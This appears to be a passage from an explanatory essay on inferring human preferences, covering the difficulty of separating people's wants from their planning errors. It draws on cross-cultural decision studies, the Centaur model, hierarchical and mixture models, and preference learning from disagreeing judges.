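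A more serious objection is that reading an algorithm also takes interpretation. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that the method works only if the variables mean what their names suggest. Without its labels, the second algorithm calculates a number, x, from Bob's behaviour and calls if x is below 0.5. The same instructions could mean that Alice is trying to lose, if x is her chance of winning, or that she is trying to win Bob's money and thinks his confidence is a bluff, if x is his. Philosophers call the problem of connecting symbols to what they stand for *symbol grounding*, and it is harder for a brain, where nobody has labelled anything.

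A researcher could try to work out what x means by comparing it with the results of many hands. If x is usually high when Bob goes on to win, it is probably Alice's estimate of his chances. But this assumes that she judges poker hands reasonably well. If she is reliably wrong, x could be her estimate of her own chances. So the researcher needs an assumption about how well Alice forms beliefs, though this is weaker than an assumption about her whole planner. Looking inside the algorithms can still rule out some accounts. Neither algorithm looks like that of an indifferent planner, for instance, because such a planner would not need to estimate anybody's chances.

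### Borrowing people's models of one another

*Figuring out what Alice wants, part I*, which Armstrong calls very preliminary, sketches a theory of "model fragments" using algorithms that behave alike but differ internally. He links the idea to interpretability, the study of what goes on inside machine learning systems. He later set out a broader research agenda for combining a person's preferences into a single utility function. An episode of the Future of Life Institute's *AIAP* podcast describes this agenda as a kind of inverse reinforcement learning in which an artificial intelligence does most of the inferring, while people supply the assumptions, definitions and learning method.

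Some of these assumptions might come from the models that people have of one another. If Armstrong is right that people have a built-in way of interpreting each other, a system could try to learn it and apply it to Ruth. This would have a clear advantage over collecting verdicts one at a time, because the system could use the model in situations no judge had considered. Nobody would have to write down what counts as a mistake, either.

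The system would still have to find the model. If it looked inside a judge's brain, it would have to work out which activity represented Ruth's wants and which represented her errors, which is the same problem as with Alice's algorithm. If it inferred the model from the judge's verdicts, it would need to assume something about how reliably the judge says what she thinks. Even a perfect copy of the judge's model might be wrong about how Ruth plans.

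People's models of the same person also differ. Ruth's trainer may think everyone who joins a gym wants to be fit and members who don't go lack willpower. Her sister may think Ruth has never liked exercise and is too polite to cancel. A system that copied the trainer's model would nag Ruth to go, and one that copied her sister's would cancel her membership.

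## Do people plan alike enough for one model to fit everyone?

People in many countries make the same kinds of error, but the size of an error varies between people, and one person's errors vary between tasks. A single human planner model would fit everyone only if errors matched in size as well as kind.

### One mistake in eleven countries

In *Comparing experience- and description-based economic preferences across 11 countries* (Anllo, Bavard and colleagues, 2024), 561 people in countries including Argentina and Japan learned by trial and error what eight abstract symbols were worth. Some symbols gave 10 points and others gave 1 point, each with a fixed probability, and otherwise they gave nothing. Participants chose between two symbols at a time, always in the same pairs, and after each choice they saw the results for both.

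One symbol had a one-in-four chance of paying 10 points, so it was worth 2.5 points on average, but it always appeared beside a better one. Another had a three-in-four chance of paying 1 point, an average of 0.75, but it always appeared beside a worse one. When the researchers then offered these two symbols together, participants chose the more valuable one 33 per cent of the time, according to an earlier version of the study, *Outcome context-dependence is not WEIRD* (Anlló, Bavard and colleagues, 2023). In every country they chose it less than half the time. When the researchers instead wrote out the prizes and the odds, participants chose the better of the same two gambles about 60 per cent of the time.

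People apparently remember how an option compared with the one offered alongside it better than what it was worth. The researchers' summary, *Reinforcement learning shapes economic preferences in 11 [very different] countries*, compares this to choosing a questionable seafood restaurant because it beats the dreadful taco place round the corner, even though a decent restaurant is two blocks away.

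This habit is a good candidate for a part of the planner that everyone shares, but choices between written gambles varied more. For both, Anlló and colleagues estimated a number, v, between 0 and 1, such that a 10-point prize feels like 10v points to the participant and a 1-point prize feels like 1. For written gambles, the median v ranged from 0.28 in Chile to 0.62 in Israel. Suppose a participant chooses between 1 point for certain and a 25 per cent chance of 10. With the Chilean median, the gamble feels like 0.25 × 2.8 = 0.7 points, so she takes the certain point, while with the Israeli median it feels like 0.25 × 6.2 = 1.55 points, so she gambles.

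For written gambles, a statistical model in which v differed between countries had about 17 times as much support as one in which it didn't. For learned symbols, the model without country differences had about four times as much support. That is fairly weak evidence that v is the same across countries, and with about 51 people in each country, the study could have missed modest differences. The participants were also young, averaging 24 years old, and the researchers acknowledge that they may have neglected variation within countries.

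The differences over written gambles count against a single planner if v belongs in the planner, but not if it belongs in the reward function. The researchers take v to mean that each extra point is worth less than the one before. If so, it belongs in the reward function, and Chileans and Israelis could still share a planner. But 10 points were worth less than five euro cents on average, and it is hard to believe that anyone's desire for more money falls so steeply within five cents. A judge could therefore reasonably call the Chilean pattern a planning error.

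Participants' v for written gambles also had almost no correlation with their v for learned symbols (0.08). *Of Black Swans and Tossed Coins* reports an even sharper contrast within the same people. When people read about gambles, they usually avoid risk if they stand to gain and seek it if they stand to lose. The participants did the opposite when they had learned the odds from experience. A planner that predicts how Ruth chooses from a price list might therefore fail to predict how she chooses between two cafés she knows well.

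### The same patterns in different strengths

*Prospect theory* is an account of risky choice in which people judge outcomes as gains or losses, mind losses more than they enjoy gains, and give probabilities too much or too little weight. In *Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk*, Ruggeri and colleagues (2020) put the theory's original questions to 4,098 people in 19 countries. They reproduced the original result for 94 per cent of the questions, though some effects were weaker. The pattern therefore holds across many countries, but a model of a particular person's planning must also include how much more that person minds losses.

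Impatience is also similar across countries. *The globalizability of temporal discounting* (Ruggeri, Pascu and Rutherford, 2022) reports on 13,629 people in 61 countries, who answered questions in their own currencies. Columbia University Mailman School of Public Health's *Economic Inequality and Instability Impacts Long-Term Decision-Making Around the World* gives the example of choosing between $500 today and $550 in 12 months. Inconsistencies in how people weigh the future were about equally common across the sample. Lower-income groups did not differ significantly from others, but people in countries with high inflation and greater inequality made more extreme or inconsistent choices.

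Some of this may be good planning. If prices rise by 50 per cent a year, 550 units of local currency will buy in twelve months what 367 buy today, so it makes sense to take the 500 now. A planner receives a description of the world as well as a reward function, so the same planner could be patient where prices are stable and impatient where they rise quickly. A researcher who left out inflation would wrongly conclude that people in the high-inflation country plan differently or care less about the future. But steady inflation doesn't explain the inconsistent choices, because it gives people no reason to choose inconsistently.

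*Parsing cultural impacts on regret and risk*, another small study, tested whether people in different countries take the same things into account when they gamble. In the study, 117 people in China, Iran and the United Kingdom gambled on wheels of fortune. The researchers divided them into six groups, two from each country, and looked for the model that best fitted each group. All six models included the regret a person expected to feel if the other wheel would have paid more. Five also included a response to risk, and the exception was the model for one of the Chinese groups. When the researchers combined the two Chinese groups, the best models included risk again, so the exception may only reflect the small number of people in each group.

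These results suit a shared-form model better than one fixed planner.

### Harder games, more mistakes

One fixed level of skill may not be enough to model even a single person. Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2025) collected 93,460 decisions by 4,673 people in the United States for *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making with machine learning*. Each person played 20 of 2,416 simple games, in which two players chose at the same time between two options and their combined choices determined how many points each won. Nobody learned the results until the end, so players couldn't improve by practising.

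The researchers trained a neural network to predict the choices and compared simpler models against it. A model scores 0 per cent if it predicts no better than random guessing, and 100 per cent if it predicts as well as the network. In the table, a player who reasons one step ahead expects the opponent to choose at random, and a player who reasons two steps ahead expects the opponent to reason one step ahead.

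| Model of the players | Score |
|---|---|
| Both reason perfectly | 22% |
| One step of reasoning, caution about risk, and the same amount of random error in every game | 82% |
| Two steps of reasoning, with random error that depends on the game | 96% |
| A mixture of reasoning depths, with both the mixture and the error depending on the game | 97% |

Most of the improvement over the second model therefore came from letting the amount of error vary. Zhu and colleagues then built an index of each game's complexity, based on features such as the number of reasoning steps it requires and how hard it is to compare the options. They tested it on 1,008 new people and 500 new games. In games with a higher index, players took longer and were less sure they had made the best choice, though both correlations were modest (0.23 and 0.24).

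A method that ignores a problem's complexity will misjudge what people want. Suppose one option is worth 2 more to Ruth than another. If β is 1, she chooses it 88 per cent of the time. In a harder problem, her β might fall to 0.25, and she would choose it only 62 per cent of the time. A method that still assumes a β of 1 will infer that the option is worth only 0.5 more to her, a quarter of the true figure. If the harder problem were about her pension, she would appear to hardly care about it when she in fact finds pensions confusing.

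A single planner could take complexity into account, because complexity is a feature of the problem and not of the person. But some apparent errors in these games may reflect what the players want. The complexity index includes how unequally a game pays the two players. Someone who dislikes unfair results may deliberately turn down the most profitable option in an unequal game, and a model that assumes she cares only about her own points will classify her choice as a mistake. This would also fit the longer response times, if people hesitate between money and fairness.

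The study also provides little evidence about how people differ. The researchers fitted their models to the share of players who chose each option in each game, and they focused on differences between games, not between participants. If half the players were excellent and half were guessing, the shares could look much the same as if everyone were mediocre.

### How far ahead one person looks

Felso (2024), in *Developing and Validating a Model-Based Method for Measuring People's Subjective Planning Costs*, fitted a model to each participant. Participants did a task that records how they gather information before choosing a route. The model assumes that thinking has costs, including a cost for looking further into the future, and that people plan as well as they can given those costs. Felso used Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning to infer each participant's costs from the information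 they looked at.

When an experiment altered the cost of looking ahead, the method could reliably recover individual differences in this cost for around 70 per cent of people. That is encouraging for shared-form models, but nearly a third of people had no reliable estimate, even in a task that records much more about their planning than ordinary behaviour would. The inferred costs also failed to predict answers to questionnaires about planning, regret and life satisfaction, although Felso found some smaller correlations in exploratory analyses. The questionnaires might be inaccurate because people like to present themselves as good planners, or the costs might describe how people behave in this task and not how they plan their lives. Felso leaves open whether the costs are stable traits and whether they change with context.

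This approach moves the boundary between planner and reward function. A short-sighted plan looks like an error if we consider only the route. But if Ruth finds looking ahead unpleasant, she plans this way partly because she wants to avoid it, and her plan may be the best one for her. An assistant could do the tedious planning itself and let her choose between the results, without deciding whether to call her irrational.

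### Predicting everybody

If a shared-form model needs so many personal details, one very large model trained on everyone's behaviour might learn them itself. Binz and colleagues (2025) tried something like this in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. They further trained an existing language model on more than ten million choices made by over 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. Their model, Centaur, predicted new participants' choices better than specialised psychological models did in nearly every experiment.

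Centaur isn't a single human planner model, although it looks like a single model of everyone. It predicts a person's next choice from a description of the task and their earlier choices, so after a few choices from each, it can make quite different predictions for Ruth and Tom. More importantly, nothing in it corresponds to a reward function. Like the best predictor in Shah and colleagues' experiment, it could correctly predict how Ruth spends her evenings without revealing what she wants.

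A researcher might try to get a planner out of Centaur by changing the instructions. Most experiments give participants an aim, such as winning as many points as possible. The researcher could treat this aim as R, rewrite it, and see how the predicted behaviour changes. Centaur would then serve as p. This would work only if Centaur's predictions depend on the instructions and the original participants wanted what the instructions told them to want. The second condition is a normative assumption.

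Critics doubt that people plan alike enough for one model to fit everyone. Xie and Zhu (2025), in *Centaur may have learned a shortcut that explains away psychological tasks*, argue that much of Centaur's accuracy comes from patterns in people's earlier choices and remains when the task description is removed. If someone has pressed the left button nine times, she will probably press it again, whatever she is trying to achieve. A model that relies on such patterns will make the same prediction when the aim changes, much as an indifferent planner returns the same policy for every reward function.

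Bowers and colleagues object that Centaur doesn't share people's limits. In their tests it could recall 256 digits, while most people manage about seven. An assistant's model of human planning has to be right about situations nobody has tested, so this result matters even though no experiment in Centaur's training asked people to remember that many digits. A good predictor is still useful as a yardstick, as the neural network was for the matrix games, because it shows how much a simpler model has missed.

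### How much of a difference comes from wants?

Statisticians often describe a population with a *hierarchical model*, in which each person has her own parameters and the parameters follow a distribution that the model also estimates. This is a natural way to build a shared-form model. When there is little data about Ruth, the estimates of her parameters depend more on data about other people.

Suppose people feel an extra pull towards spending the evening at home, which they would rather resist. In the population this pull averages 1, with a standard deviation of 0.5. A short test puts Ruth's pull at 2.5, with a standard error of 0.5. The population and the test are equally informative, so the model's estimate is halfway between them, at 1.75. This is a sensible correction if Ruth's score was too high by chance, but it underestimates her problem if she is unusually easy to tempt. If a longer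 test gave the same score with a standard error of 0.1, the estimate would be 2.44, so people who need an unusual model also need to supply more data.

Hierarchical models don't remove the need for a normative assumption. Let v be how much more a person values exercise than an evening at home, and t how strongly home tempts her against her own wishes. Her visits to the gym reveal only the difference,

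d = v − t

Suppose v and t vary independently in the population, each following a bell curve, with standard deviations σᵥ and σₜ. When the model sees that Tom goes more often than Ruth, its best estimate of the difference in their wants is

v(Tom) − v(Ruth) = [σᵥ² / (σᵥ² + σₜ²)] × [d(Tom) − d(Ruth)]

The fraction in the first pair of brackets is the share of the difference that the model attributes to what they want:

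| How much planning varies, compared with wants (σₜ / σᵥ) | Share attributed to wants | Share attributed to planning |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 100% | 0% |
| Half as much | 80% | 20% |
| Equally | 50% | 50% |
| Twice as much | 20% | 80% |

The single human planner model, in the first row, is one end of a scale, and the evidence that people differ in planning is a reason to move away from it. But we can't tell from gym records how far to move, because they show only the combined variation, σᵥ² + σₜ². Adding the same amount to everybody's v and t would also leave every visit unchanged.

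To estimate σₜ, a researcher needs several choices from each person in tasks where she already knows what people want, such as games played for points. She then has to assume that people's planning varies as much at the gym as it does in the games. The near-zero correlation between written gambles and learned symbols suggests this may be a poor assumption.

### A few kinds of planner

A *mixture model* assumes that the population contains a small number of planners and that each person uses one of them. With K types, the probability of a person's behaviour is

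P(π) = w₁P(π | p₁, R) + … + w_K P(π | p_K, R)

where each w is the share of people who belong to that type. This suits cases like Ruth and Tom, where one person foresees her own temptations and the other doesn't, and there is no obvious scale between them.

The model needs choices that differ between the types. Ruth and Tom both take the flat-rate contract, so that choice doesn't distinguish them. But suppose the gym offers to fine members for every week they miss. Tom, who knows his weakness, might accept the fine to make himself go. Ruth expects to go anyway and sees no point in it. Their answers would distinguish the two types, provided both understood the offer and neither accepted it just to please the staff.

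A mixture of planner types fails if people fall between the types or change type with the situation. For example, someone might foresee that she will skip the gym but not that she will overspend at Christmas. The researcher also has to choose the number of types. Using too few puts unusual people in the wrong type, while using too many leads to the same problem as using separate planners.

### When nobody knows why judges differ

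Judges differ too, often for reasons missing from a system's data. Siththaranjan and colleagues (2024) use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects people's answers but isn't in the data, such as their culture, their aims or the standard they have in mind. They prove in *Distributional Preference Learning* that the usual way of learning one score from comparisons combines people's answers by a voting rule called the *Borda count*. An option does well under this rule if it wins a large share of its comparisons with the others.

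For example, suppose 100 judges rank three things an assistant could do after Ruth misses a month at the gym. Fifty-five rank cancelling her membership first, leaving her alone second and nagging her last. The other 45 rank leaving her alone first, nagging her second and cancelling her membership last.

| Action | Wins against the other two | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Cancel | 55% against leaving her alone, 55% against nagging | 1.10 |
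| Leave her alone | 45% against cancelling, 100% against nagging | 1.45 |
| Nag | 45% against cancelling, 0% against leaving her alone | 0.45 |

The system learns to leave Ruth alone, although most of the judges would rather cancel. If nagging had not been an option, it would have learned to cancel. This may be a decent compromise, but nobody chose this voting rule, and a single score for each action doesn't show that the judges disagreed.

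Siththaranjan and colleagues therefore have the system learn a range of possible scores for each action. Cancelling would get a wide range, because some judges like it best and others like it least, and a cautious system could avoid it or ask Ruth. The method needs no information about who the judges are. But a 55–45 split can also arise if every judge is nearly indifferent and answers almost at random. A researcher needs more than one answer from each judge to tell these cases apart reliably. If she repeats the question, nearly indifferent judges will give the same answer about half the time, while judges with firm opinions nearly always will.

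With several answers from each person, a system can also learn a personal reward function. Poddar and colleagues (2024) do this by having a program infer a hidden description of each user from a few of her comparisons. Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, describe each user as a weighted combination of a few shared reward functions,

R(user) = w₁R₁ + w₂R₂ + … 

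so that about ten answers are enough to place a new user. This fails for someone whose wants are not a combination of the shared ones, and it can fail for someone whose ten answers happened to concern the wrong topics.

These methods personalise the reward function but generally assume that everybody compares answers with the same kind of random error. If Ruth mistakes long answers for careful ones, the system will treat her mistake as a preference for long answers and give her more of them. These methods therefore apply a version of the single human planner model to judging instead of acting.

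Knowing what each person wants also doesn't settle what to do when one action affects several people. Gates, Griffiths and Dragan (2020), in *How to Be Helpful to Multiple People at Once*, asked participants to choose a single drink for two guests who valued the options differently. Participants mostly chose the drink that was best for the less satisfied guest, even though another might have given the two more satisfaction in total. A system following this rule would need to measure everyone's satisfaction on the same scale, and it would get the scale wrong if it mistook poor planning for weak wants.

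### Whose onions?

*Culturally-attuned AI* (Oliveira, Li and colleagues, 2025) applies inverse reinforcement learning to groups instead of individuals. The researchers recruited 190 people in the United States who identified as White and 110 who identified as Latino. Each participant played a cooking game in which two chefs make onion soup in separate halves of a kitchen. The participant's onions were close to the stove. The other chef, controlled by a computer, had to walk further and signalled for help. The participant could pass an onion across a bridge, but this took time away from making soup.

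In the first round, Latino players passed 0.24 onions for every soup they delivered, and White players passed 0.14. The difference of 0.10 is smaller than the standard deviation within either group (0.28 and 0.21). Oliveira and colleagues then trained one program on each group's play. If having onions in one's own pot is worth 1, the other chef having an onion was worth 0.08 to the program trained on White players and 0.27 to the one trained on Latino players. The program trained on Latino players also donated more often in a simulated game about giving away money. The researchers haven't yet tested whether Latino and White people differ in the same way in the donation game.

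The design can't distinguish differing rewards from differing planners. The researchers used the same maximum entropy method for both groups, so any difference in behaviour had to appear in the reward function. They assumed the first row of the table about Ruth and Tom, which could be correct, but several differences in planning would produce similar results. Players in one group might more often overlook the signal for help, underestimate how long it takes to pass an onion, or help because they mistakenly expect the other chef to return the favour. The researchers didn't ask players what they believed about the other chef.

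Skill also affects the measure of sharing. A player who passes one onion and delivers five soups scores 0.20, while a slower cook who passes one onion and delivers three soups scores 0.33 and looks more generous. The researchers trained the programs on the players' movements, not on this score, but they relied on the score to show that the groups differed.

The groups also differed in gender. About 48 per cent of the Latino players were men, compared with 22 per cent of the White players. Men shared more than women, and this effect was twice as large as the cultural one. The cultural difference remained when the researchers controlled for gender, age and politics, but the programs learned from each group's combined play without these controls. Part of the gap between 0.08 and 0.27 may therefore reflect gender. Because each program learned from a whole group, its reward function may also not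 describe any particular player, for example if most people in the group shared nothing and a few shared every onion.

The third round shows how hard it is to distinguish what people want from how they plan, even within one group. Players who had received onions from the other chef in the second round shared much more in the third. The kindness may have changed what they wanted by making them more generous, or it may have affected their planning by reminding them that the bridge was there.

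The researchers could test for differences in planning by adding a round with no other chef. Everyone would then have the same aim, to make as much soup as possible, so any difference in speed or wasted steps would count as a difference in planning, assuming both groups care equally about the score. Paying for each soup would make that assumption safer, since players in this study earned the same amount however many they delivered. The researchers could fit a planner to each player in the solo round, then keep it fixed while inferring how much the player values helping. A solo round would not show whether someone overlooks calls for help, so the researchers would also have to ask players what they had noticed.
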